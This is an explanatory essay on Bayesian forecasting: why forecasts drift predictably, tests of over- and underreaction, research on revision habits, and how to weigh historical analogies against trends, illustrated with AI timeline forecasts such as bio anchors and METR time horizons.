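All this assumes that forecasters trust their later judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person eating spaghetti who expects to have forgotten the meal a year later. Her confidence that she ate it will fall, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that people with a phobia of flying may expect to fear a crash once they are on the plane, but they needn't adopt that fear today.

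### Yudkowsky's complaint and Lewis's reply

Yudkowsky wrote in a Facebook post that a slightly better Bayesian spends life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" after making the same updates six years earlier. He thought a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk. He also wondered whether Metaculus, a forecasting website, would do better if it forecast what its own forecast would be in three years.

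Gregory Lewis replied that only the average of the later forecasts is fixed. If their distribution is skewed, a small move in one direction can be much more likely than a larger move in the other. In January 2022, for instance, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Lewis imagined that the next piece of news would either raise this to 63% or lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall. Anyone who thinks Macron will probably win should expect most of the news to favour him, so a series of small rises is the most likely path.

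A forecast can drift away from the more likely outcome. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers have an 8% chance of dying. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, although they will probably survive. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a pilot plant to win funding, but doubts that it will work, should expect the forecast to rise before it falls.

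Lewis also thought that other people moving towards a forecaster's position was weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose the consensus gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. A forecaster who had said 99% for all ten would have seen the consensus move towards them nine times, but their average squared error would be 0.098, worse than the original consensus's 0.090.

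One commenter thought Yudkowsky was complaining only that people should have revised their AI forecasts sooner. That claim is more defensible, but it depends on what evidence was available at the time, because the direction of the revisions doesn't show whether they came too late.

### Ten years of waiting

The clearest case of harmless drift is a forecast of whether an event will happen before a deadline, when it could happen at any time. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and believes the hazard rate is constant. The chance of getting through all ten years without it is 0.6, so the chance of getting through any one year is the tenth root of 0.6, or about 0.95. This means the technology has about a 5% chance of arriving in each year,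 if it hasn't arrived already.

After one year without arrival, nine years remain, and the forecast should be

1 − 0.6^(9/10) ≈ 36.9%

After five years it should be 1 − 0.6^(5/10), or 22.5%. The forecaster can predict all of this at the start, but should still say 40%. There is a 5.0% chance that the technology arrives in the first year, which would send the forecast to 100%, and a 95.0% chance that it doesn't:

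5.0% × 100% + 95.0% × 36.9% ≈ 40%

Each year the forecast is about nineteen times as likely to fall as to jump. It has a 60% chance of falling every year until the deadline and ending at zero. Someone who studies only technologies that haven't arrived will see only falling forecasts, because the jumps that offset those falls occurred in forecasts for technologies that did arrive.

Constant observation can even make it certain that a probability will rise temporarily. Pruss (2023) discusses a cable engineer who is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. If the wait begins at eight, there is bound to be a later moment when some of the morning has passed and he hasn't come, so the afternoon has become more likely. But at any time chosen beforehand, the average probability of an afternoon visit is still one half, so the temporary rise is no reason to bet on the afternoon in advance.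 For example, if he is equally likely to come at any moment between eight and four, there is a one-in-eight chance that he comes before nine, which reduces the probability of an afternoon visit to zero. Otherwise that probability rises to 4/7, and 7/8 × 4/7 is one half. Pruss also proves that people who update in separate steps can't be certain that their probability will ever exceed its present value.

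### What waiting does to the forecast date

With a known, constant hazard rate, the median wait in this example is 13.6 years. After five years without success, it is still 13.6 years, so the median date has moved five years later. For a technology of this kind, a sound forecast could always be thirty years away, as in the old joke about fusion power.

Even the average of later medians can differ from today's median, because the martingale property applies to probabilities and means, not to medians. If the technology arrives in the first year, its date will be about half a year from the start. If it doesn't, the median moves to 14.6 years from the start. Weighted by their chances, these average 13.9 years, slightly later than today's median of 13.6. The mean is 19.6 years from the start, and the later means also average 19.6. Forecasters usually publish medians, so readers can expect their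 dates to slip slightly later even on average.

The date moves much faster when the hazard rate is uncertain. Suppose the forecaster thinks the yearly chance of arrival is equally likely to be 10% or 1.6%. This also makes arrival within ten years 40% likely. But each year without success is evidence for the lower rate, so after five years the probability of the higher rate has fallen from 50% to 39%.

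| Years without arrival | Chance by year 10, known rate | Median arrival, known rate | Chance by year 10, uncertain rate | Median arrival, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | year 13.6 | 40% | year 14.7 |
| 1 | 36.9% | year 14.6 | 36.3% | year 16.5 |
| 5 | 22.5% | year 18.6 | 20.7% | year 24.1 |
| 9 | 5.0% | year 22.6 | 4.2% | year 32.4 |

The two forecasters barely disagree about the ten-year deadline, but over five years the uncertain one moves the median date more than nine years later. Both started with sensible beliefs and saw the same thing, though critics might call the change backpedalling. The uncertain forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance also falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%. This decline is a general property of mixtures of constant hazard rates, which *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites from the study of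 lifetimes.

A year without success can also raise the chance of success in the next. If the 40% is spread evenly over the ten years, each year starts with a 4% chance. Five empty years rule out 20 of the 100 percentage points, and 20 of the remaining 80 fall before the deadline, so the chance of arrival by then has dropped to 25%. But the chance for the sixth year has risen from 4% to 5%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same effect in a search for a lost object and notes that people find it counterintuitive. This pattern suits a technology with a known programme of work that should either succeed within the decade or fail, but it would be a poor model for one that nobody knows how to build.

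### When drift is a sign of slow updating

Lewis showed that predictable drift can be rational, but it is more common among people who update too slowly. One commenter guessed that the drift on Metaculus was twice as likely if its users were updating too slowly as if they were updating correctly, and admitted that the figure was made up. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, that ratio would raise the probability of slow updating to two-thirds.

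Economic forecasts give firmer evidence. If forecasters use all their information, an upward revision this month should not make another upward revision more likely next month. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Skewed distributions can't explain this, because the martingale property rules out such a correlation on average, whatever the distribution's shape. Some of the tests may reflect the same economic shocks, though, so they probably count as fewer than 51 independent results.

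Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a forecaster's stated probabilities, without any judgment of what the evidence meant. They define two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in the probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement in their forecast equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. If today's probability is p and tomorrow's is q, movement is (q − p)² and uncertainty goes from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q). Because the average of q is p, the average movement and the average fall in uncertainty both equal the average of q² minus p². The forecasts of people who overreact to news move too much for the certainty they gain, and those of people who underreact move too little.

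The ten-year forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and ends with none, so its expected movement is 0.24. If the technology never arrives, the ten small annual falls produce a total movement of only 0.016. If it does arrive, the movement averages about 0.58, mostly from the final jump. Weighting these figures by their probabilities, 60% and 40%, gives 0.24.

A single forecast that drifts smoothly to zero therefore doesn't show that the forecaster is irrational, even though its movement is a fifteenth of the expected amount. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no amount of smoothness in one series can show this, because some sound process would often produce a series that smooth. Very large movement can show irrationality, since a sound forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69.

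Their main test combines many forecasts, and they recommend using it only when the total movement across those forecasts is at least 3. Reaching that total would take about thirteen completed questions like the ten-year example. A forecaster who makes only one or two long-range technology forecasts will never have enough completed questions to use the test as recommended.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified, so on average people revised too much rather than too little. Random errors in reporting probabilities also increase movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this result. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers removed rapid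 changes that looked like trading noise. A forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong, for example by updating correctly on the wrong evidence.

To apply the test to a series of expected dates, a critic also needs to know the forecaster's range. A five-year shift is large for a forecaster who was sure of the date to within a year, but small for one whose range covered a century. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected movement in such a series equals the expected fall in variance. Probabilities for fixed deadlines are easier to check.

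### Counting each historical case once

Counting the same analogy more than once can make a forecast drift without justification. In the earlier odds example, one old technology with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised a forecast from 20% to 43%. If the forecaster applies the same ratio again after reading about the case in a magazine, the forecast rises to 69%, and a third time raises it to 87%, even though the forecaster has still learned about only one technology.

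Once a forecaster has taken a historical case into account, it is part of their prior. Hearing someone else cite it might show that the other person finds it persuasive, but it gives no new information about how long the old technology took. People who talk mostly to one another can easily count the same case more than once, because each conversation about the Wright brothers feels like more support.

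A forecaster should update once on each case that is new to them, and update less if it shares its causes with cases already counted. In the earlier example with two possible rates of jumps, the forecast fell from 15% to about 14% after a smooth case and rose to about 22% after a jump. The next history has an 85% chance of being smooth, so someone who reads one after another should expect mostly small falls, offset on average by occasional larger rises. These updates also obey the martingale property, so a forecaster who expects the reading to lower the forecast on average should lower it now.

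A forecaster who learns a new fact about an old case should correct that case. For example, the forecast based on waits of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years had a median of 28 years. If the forecaster discovers that work on the 40-year technology began twenty years earlier than the record says, 60 should replace 40, which raises the median to 31 years. Adding 60 as a fifth case would count that technology twice and raise the median to 33 years.

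### Cases that were known but never considered

Sometimes a forecaster has known about a case for years and only now notices that it is relevant. Philosophers study this as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades about a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity explained it, and he rightly became more confident in his theory. But the shift already had a probability of 1, and under Bayes' theorem, learning something that is already certain cannot change the probability of anything else.

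Daniel Garber and two other philosophers proposed in 1983 that what Einstein learned was that his theory implied the shift. Similarly, a forecaster may discover that a familiar technology meets the rule for the reference class. The proposal conflicts with standard Bayesian theory, which assumes that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't solve the original problem.

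Howson had earlier suggested asking how far people would change their minds if they were learning the old fact now. The question is useful to forecasters but can be hard to answer. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) objects that the old fact may be entangled with other beliefs, so nobody can say exactly what a person would think without it. Someone who feels that big technologies take decades to spread may have got that feeling from electricity. If so, electricity has already influenced their prior, and adding it as a new case would partly count it twice.

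The simplest remedy is to redo the forecast as if every hypothesis and case had been included from the start, which LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* describes as the usual Bayesian approach. If the forecaster with four waiting times remembers a fifth technology that meets the same rule, the new forecast should be the one they would have made from all five at the start. This works best if the original prior came from a written list. If it came from general impressions, the forecaster has to guess how much the remembered case had already influenced it, and should update less if that influence was probably large.

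An old case can also suggest a possibility that the forecaster hadn't considered, such as a government suddenly paying for a crash programme. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to add the new hypothesis while keeping the odds between the existing ones the same. If two hypotheses had odds of 1 to 2, and the new one seems as likely as the first, the odds become 1 to 2 to 1. The first hypothesis then drops from a third to a quarter, although no evidence has counted against it. The martingale property doesn't rule out this change, because it covers only the possibilities that the forecaster already had in mind. The forecaster again has to use judgment to decide how much probability to give the new hypothesis.

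## What studies of forecasters show about small and large revisions

Thousands of finished forecasts can show whether forecasters revise by the right amount, which a single smoothly drifting forecast can't. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournament produced more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions, half of which closed within 81 days. The forecasters in the main analysis worked alone and could revise whenever they liked.

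The researchers measured how many different forecasts a person made per question, how many percentage points each revision covered, and how often the person confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that a president will lose office by a certain date, enters 25% again, moves to 45%, and then drops to 9%. That person has made three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average revision of 28 points. The 515 people in the main sample averaged two forecasts per question and 20 points per revision.

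The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of their questions and accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared error. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36, the same as someone who always put 58% on the right answer. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay the same.

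| Habit | Low | Score | High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that confirmed the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters revised often and in small steps. Those who ranked in the top 2% in a season, called superforecasters, later made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by an average of 11 points per revision.

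The choice of questions may explain part of the link between small revisions and accuracy. In 73% of them, timing mattered and the event did not happen, so a good forecast would often have fallen gradually as the deadline approached. The remaining group would include any question about a technology that arrives before its deadline. In that group, the link was only about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, although far fewer people had answered enough of those questions to test it.

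### Why shrinking revisions does not help

People who made small revisions mostly had better first forecasts. The size of a person's revisions was almost three times as strongly related to the accuracy of their first forecast on a question as to that of their last. How often a person revised was strongly related to the accuracy of their last forecast but unrelated to that of their first.

Suppose the evidence eventually supports a probability of 80%. A forecaster who began at 70% needs to raise their estimate by ten points, and one who began at 30% needs to raise it by fifty. If the second forecaster copies the habits of the first and cuts every revision by 30%, they finish at 65% instead of 80%.

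Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller or larger revisions. Shrinking the revisions made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20–30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Even those who made small revisions would have gained slightly from larger ones.

The forecasts nevertheless moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how much forecasts move with how much certainty is gained. Only forecasters who made small revisions came close to passing. The two results are compatible, because a forecaster can revise back and forth too much and still finish too close to where they started.

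The tournament also included a randomised experiment. Each season, about half the newcomers received roughly an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. Training improved accuracy by 8–10%, and trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller. The researchers estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a 95% interval of 9% to 55%.

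That estimate is weaker evidence than the effect of training, because the researchers randomised who received training but not how far people revised. Someone who learns to start from a base rate will probably make a better first forecast and then need smaller revisions, so smaller revisions may accompany better accuracy without causing it. The training didn't tell people to revise in small steps, and the researchers warn against giving that advice.

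Small changes can be a bad sign. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study of companies' supply-chain forecasts in which experts adjusted a statistical model's predictions. Their small adjustments made the predictions worse, while their large ones made them better. One possible reason is that some experts made small changes to look attentive but made large ones only when they had a real reason.

### Weak and strong evidence

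People can overreact to some news and underreact to other news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest why. People usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards some middling value. As a result, they make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. In the simplest version of the model:

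perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

Strength here is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When β and k are both 1, people judge the strength correctly. The further β falls below 1, the less they distinguish between weak and strong evidence.

The researchers tested the model in four settings, beginning with abstract experiments on cards. In the first, 500 people saw a card from either a green or a purple deck, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated the chance that it came from each. If 64% of the green deck and 36% of the purple deck are spades, drawing a spade favours green by 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1. People revised too much when the evidence was weaker than roughly this level and too little when it was stronger. In a second experiment, in which the decks were not always equally likely at the start, the switch from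 revising too much to revising too little came at 68%, or about 2.1 to 1.

The first experiment gave k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. With those values, people treat a likelihood ratio of 1.2 as about 1.27, a ratio of 5 as about 3.5, and a ratio of 20 as 7.6. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 20 would move to 88%, when the evidence supports 95%. Earlier experiments of this type had mostly found that people revise too little, but those that showed people a single card or chip never used a mix weaker than 60 to 40.

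The second setting was a basketball game. The researchers gave 500 fans a score, the time left and the actual chance of winning, then told them whether the next shots went in. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, and fans gave it about 1.6 times the right weight. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of the right weight. On the fitted curve, fans switched from overweighting evidence to underweighting it at a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, much lower than with cards. Forecasters therefore can't treat 1.8 as the dividing line in every subject, because the moderate strength of evidence that people have in mind varies by subject.

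The other two settings were betting on about 260,000 sporting events and trading in options on the American stock market. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in these markets, so the researchers used a version of Augenblick and Rabin's test. Prices moved too much early on, when news usually reveals little about the outcome, and generally moved too little near the end, when news reveals more. In the options market, this shift came about ten days before the contracts expired. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the experiments, because other biases can also make prices move too much.

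### When the pattern breaks

The model assumes that people notice the evidence, know which way it points, make a reasonable guess at its strength, and partly allow for the guess being rough. People who ignore faint clues will underreact to weak evidence, and people who can't tell which way the evidence points usually will too.

Another exception arises when the strength of evidence depends on two things and people notice mainly one. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) showed people a firm's monthly profits. Some judged whether the firm was good or bad, and others forecast its later profits. The right forecast depended on the size of the latest surprise and how much of it would persist, but people paid more attention to the size.

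Suppose profits come in $10 million above expectations, but only a tenth of such a surprise lasts until the next month. The forecast for that month should rise by about $1 million. Someone who assumes that half will last raises it by $5 million, which is $4 million too much. A $20 million surprise is stronger evidence, but the same assumption leads to a larger overreaction, making the forecast $8 million too high.

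In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) conclude that neglecting a single feature leads to the usual pattern, but neglecting several can make people overreact to both weak and strong evidence. Getting people to notice a neglected feature helps, but it can also make them give less weight to another. When the researchers drew attention to persistence, people gave it more weight and the size of the surprise less.

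Estimates of how common over-inference is also depend on which other errors researchers allow for. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, estimated many biases together in a laboratory experiment and found that the most common was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a streak is likely to continue. Allowing for such biases made over-inference look less widespread.

### One striking case

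The psychologists Griffin and Tversky had found a similar problem decades earlier, in experiments published in 1992 as *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. Tversky (1990) summarises the experiments in *Decision Under Conflict*. They separated the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. People respond mostly to strength, so they are overconfident when evidence is extreme but thin, and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful.

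For example, suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three throws favour a bias towards heads by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Ten heads in seventeen throws give the same ratio, because heads again lead by three. The unbroken run looks more convincing, although the evidence is equally strong.

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 84 people at meetings of psychologists, including several who had written statistics textbooks. Across the survey's questions, respondents placed too much confidence in small samples. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had reached statistical significance (z = 2.23) and asked for the chance that a repeat with ten people would also be significant on a one-sided test. Even if the true effect is exactly as large as the first result, the expected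 z in the smaller experiment is 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58. Significance requires 1.645, so the chance is a little under 50%.

Tversky and Kahneman use the "law of small numbers" as a joking name for the belief that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it came from. They add that people therefore expect samples to vary less than they do. A forecaster with this belief who sees four technologies arrive after similar waits will expect a fifth to take about as long, and will make the predictive interval too narrow.

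A vivid historical analogy has great strength but little weight. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of mass, but in a count of how often technologies jump, they count as one jump, the same as an advance of a hundred years. In the earlier example with two possible rates of jumps, one jump favoured the higher rate by 5 to 1, and seven smooth histories would cancel it. Few people find seven smooth histories as memorable as the bomb. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength.

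Their main result alone does not imply that people overrate every historical case. A ratio of 5 to 1 is well above the point where people in the card experiment switched from overreacting to underreacting, so they would probably have underreacted to a jump they had found by fair sampling. But people usually hear about the bomb because it was a jump, which brings the ratio close to 1, where they are likely to overreact.

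The error measured with cards is also small in absolute terms. If an analogy deserves a ratio of 1.2, a forecast of 20% should rise to 23%, and the card results suggest that people would raise it to 24%. Someone who goes from 20% to 60% after hearing about the bomb is treating it as evidence of 6 to 1. A more plausible explanation for such a large jump is that they noticed how dramatic the case was and neglected how it was chosen or how relevant it is, much as people noticed the size of a profit surprise and neglected its persistence. None of these experiments used historical analogies, so this explanation is untested.

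### Matching the revision to the evidence

A revision should be as large as the likelihood ratio requires. Most news about a technology is nearly as likely whether the technology will arrive soon or not, so most revisions should be small. The starting probability also matters:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 2% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4% | 23% |
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 9% | 56% |
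| 20 | 29% | 83% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |

The tournament study measured revisions in percentage points, which can hide a strong reaction. For example, a move from 2% to 4% is only two points but roughly doubles the odds.

Suppose a forecaster gives commercial fusion power a 20% chance of arriving by 2045, and a fusion company announces that it will open a plant in the 2030s. The forecaster thinks there was a 90% chance of such an announcement if fusion will arrive by 2045 and a 75% chance if it won't, since hopeful companies often announce dates. The ratio of these two chances is 1.2, so the forecast should rise to 23%.

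Suppose instead that a pilot plant runs for a month and supplies more electricity than it uses. The forecaster had put the chance of this happening by 2035 at 60% if fusion will be commercial by 2045, and at 2% otherwise. The ratio is 30, so the forecast should jump to 88% at once. Someone who moves only to 35%, because good forecasters revise in small steps, ignores most of the evidence. Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as with clinical drug trials, which release a few highly informative results.

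The forecaster had to guess all four of those probabilities, and people tend to pull guesses about the strength of evidence towards the middle. It helps to write the probabilities down before the news arrives, so that its drama can't influence them. Likewise, before reading how spectacular a historical case was, a forecaster can estimate how likely they would have been to hear of it under each hypothesis. If the two estimates are about the same, the case should hardly change the forecast.

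## Weighing analogies against direct evidence about the technology

A forecaster can express the weight of a single piece of news, such as a pilot plant's first month of power, as a likelihood ratio. But direct evidence is often a measured trend, which gives its own timeline. The forecaster then has to combine that timeline with the one from past technologies.

Suppose that, for an invented technology, analogies give a median arrival 30 years from now, and a trend in its performance gives 8 years. As with the waiting times earlier, it is easiest to work with natural logarithms, and "spread" here means the standard deviation of the logarithm. The analogies have a spread of 1.0, so their 80% range is about 8 to 108 years. The trend has a spread of 0.4 and a range of about 5 to 13 years. If the two forecasts have independent errors and both follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, Bayes'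 theorem gives each a weight of 1 ÷ spread²:

(1 × ln 30 + 6.25 × ln 8) ÷ (1 + 6.25) ≈ 2.26

This converts to about 9.6 years. The analogies get 1/7.25 of the weight, or 14%, and their share depends on how certain the trend is:

| Spread of the trend | Weight on analogies | Combined median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 23 years | 7–72 years |
| 1.0 | 50% | 15.5 years | 6–38 years |
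| 0.4 | 14% | 9.6 years | 6–15 years |
| 0.2 | 4% | 8.4 years | 7–11 years |

The analogies are equally good in every row. They get less weight only because the trend gets more precise, as it usually does when people collect more data about a technology.

Two people can therefore agree on both medians and still end up with combined forecasts six years apart, because one trusts the trend to within 0.4 and the other thinks it is as uncertain as the analogies. Arguing about how reliable the trend is would help them more than arguing about which old technologies to use. For the person who trusts the trend, doubling the analogies' median to 60 years raises the combined forecast only from 9.6 to 10.6 years.

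The formula treats the two forecasts as separate measurements of the same number. A forecaster who thinks the trend will either hold or break, and that the analogies are the only guide if it breaks, should instead mix the two distributions, as in the earlier calculation that allowed for history being irrelevant. With even odds, the median is about 11.7 years, not far from 9.6, but the 80% range runs from 5 to 70 years.

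### How well trends have predicted

Forecasters can test how far to trust a trend by checking how well extending past trends would have predicted what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and many industrial chemicals. For each past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes, extended that average by up to 20 years, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

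In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected error is then:

average squared error ÷ (yearly noise)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, τ is the number of years ahead, and the yearly noise is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The first τ comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The term τ²/m comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year. The fraction at the front adjusts for estimating the noise from only a few changes.

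A ten-year forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of 7.7 times the yearly noise. With sixteen changes, the error falls to 4.3 times, and with unlimited data it would still be 3.2 times.

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tended to follow good years, and the model fitted well once they allowed for this. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 changes in their main comparison. Some trends broke, but not badly enough to make the method useless. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied.

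We can use these results to estimate the forecast error for the invented trend. Suppose it rests on ten yearly changes and reaches the required level in 8 years. The formula gives 18.5, which doubles to 37. The square root of 37 is about 6.1, so the typical error is about 6.1 times the yearly noise. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with noise of 0.24. If the invented trend behaved the same way, the error would be about 1.5, or three years' progress. Solar panel costs fell by only 0.10 a year, with noise of 0.15, so a trend like that would have an error of about 0.9, or nine years' progress.

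Three years divided by eight is a spread of roughly 0.4, and nine divided by eight is a spread of more than 1. Each person in the hypothetical dispute could therefore be right about some real technology. They can find out who is right about this one by checking how regular its trend has been.

This is still a favourable test, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Somebody forecasting its cost in the early years could not have known that it would be dropped.

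A cost trend also doesn't show how cheap or capable a technology must become before it counts as having arrived. If uncertainty about that threshold has a spread of 0.7, the trend's total spread rises from 0.4 to √(0.4² + 0.7²), or about 0.8. The analogies then get 39% of the weight, and the combined median rises to 13.5 years.

### Combining several models

Forecasters often have more than one trend and more than one set of analogies. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommended using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result using what one knows about causes. He wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that nobody could end an argument by citing their preferred reference class.

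His example was choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food each suggest how good the meal will be, and a sensible person combines them. But someone who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour should expect to enjoy the meal less, regardless of the reviews.

Muehlhauser thought processor speeds showed when such an adjustment was right. Speeds had risen steadily for decades, through several kinds of hardware, and stopped rising around 2004 because chips were getting too hot. A researcher working for Muehlhauser went through the semiconductor industry's own forecasts to see whether anyone had predicted this. The industry had identified the main problems well ahead and warned of a possible wall in about 2003–2005, but he found nobody who had predicted that it would hit the wall. Its reports from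 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that turned out to be much too high, although it described these as targets. Engineers can evidently understand why a trend might break without knowing whether it will.

Several models provide less evidence than they seem to if they make the same mistakes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts from Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount produced. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster who uses both and finds that they agree therefore learns little more than from using one.

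### The brain as a yardstick

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, combined an analogy with a trend. Cotra used the analogy to make several estimates of the computation needed to train AGI. Most were based on the human brain, but one used all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She used the trend to project how quickly developers would get access to more computation and learn to use it efficiently. AGI would become affordable when the trend reached the required amount of computation, and her forecast centred on the 2050s.

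A retrospective from 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the strange part of the method held up well. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computation, as Cotra had assumed. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks that take hours or days, would hardly have changed the date. (AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check the requirement itself yet.)

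The big error was in the trend for effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and they were making it three times as efficient.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was the image-recognition test that Davidson also used, where the 44-fold saving over seven years is roughly 70% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like this one, whereas nobody could yet train AGI and measure the savings. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain. Cotra had also written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

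Simple arithmetic reproduces the size of the error. The largest AI systems of 2020 fell short of the requirement by about twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in about 12. When a later analyst put the measured growth rates into Davidson's updated version of the model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

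The direct evidence was the weak part of Cotra's forecast because it relied on a badly chosen comparison, using one image-recognition test to represent all of AI. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had criticised it for using single values instead of ranges for quantities like algorithmic progress. A range wide enough to include the true rate would have put much more probability on early dates.

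Some criticisms proved more accurate than others. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, but he was right that AGI could come sooner in ways the model left out. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

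### How long a task AI can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since produced a more direct trend. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

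The slope of this trend is better established than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The slope could also be wrong if METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

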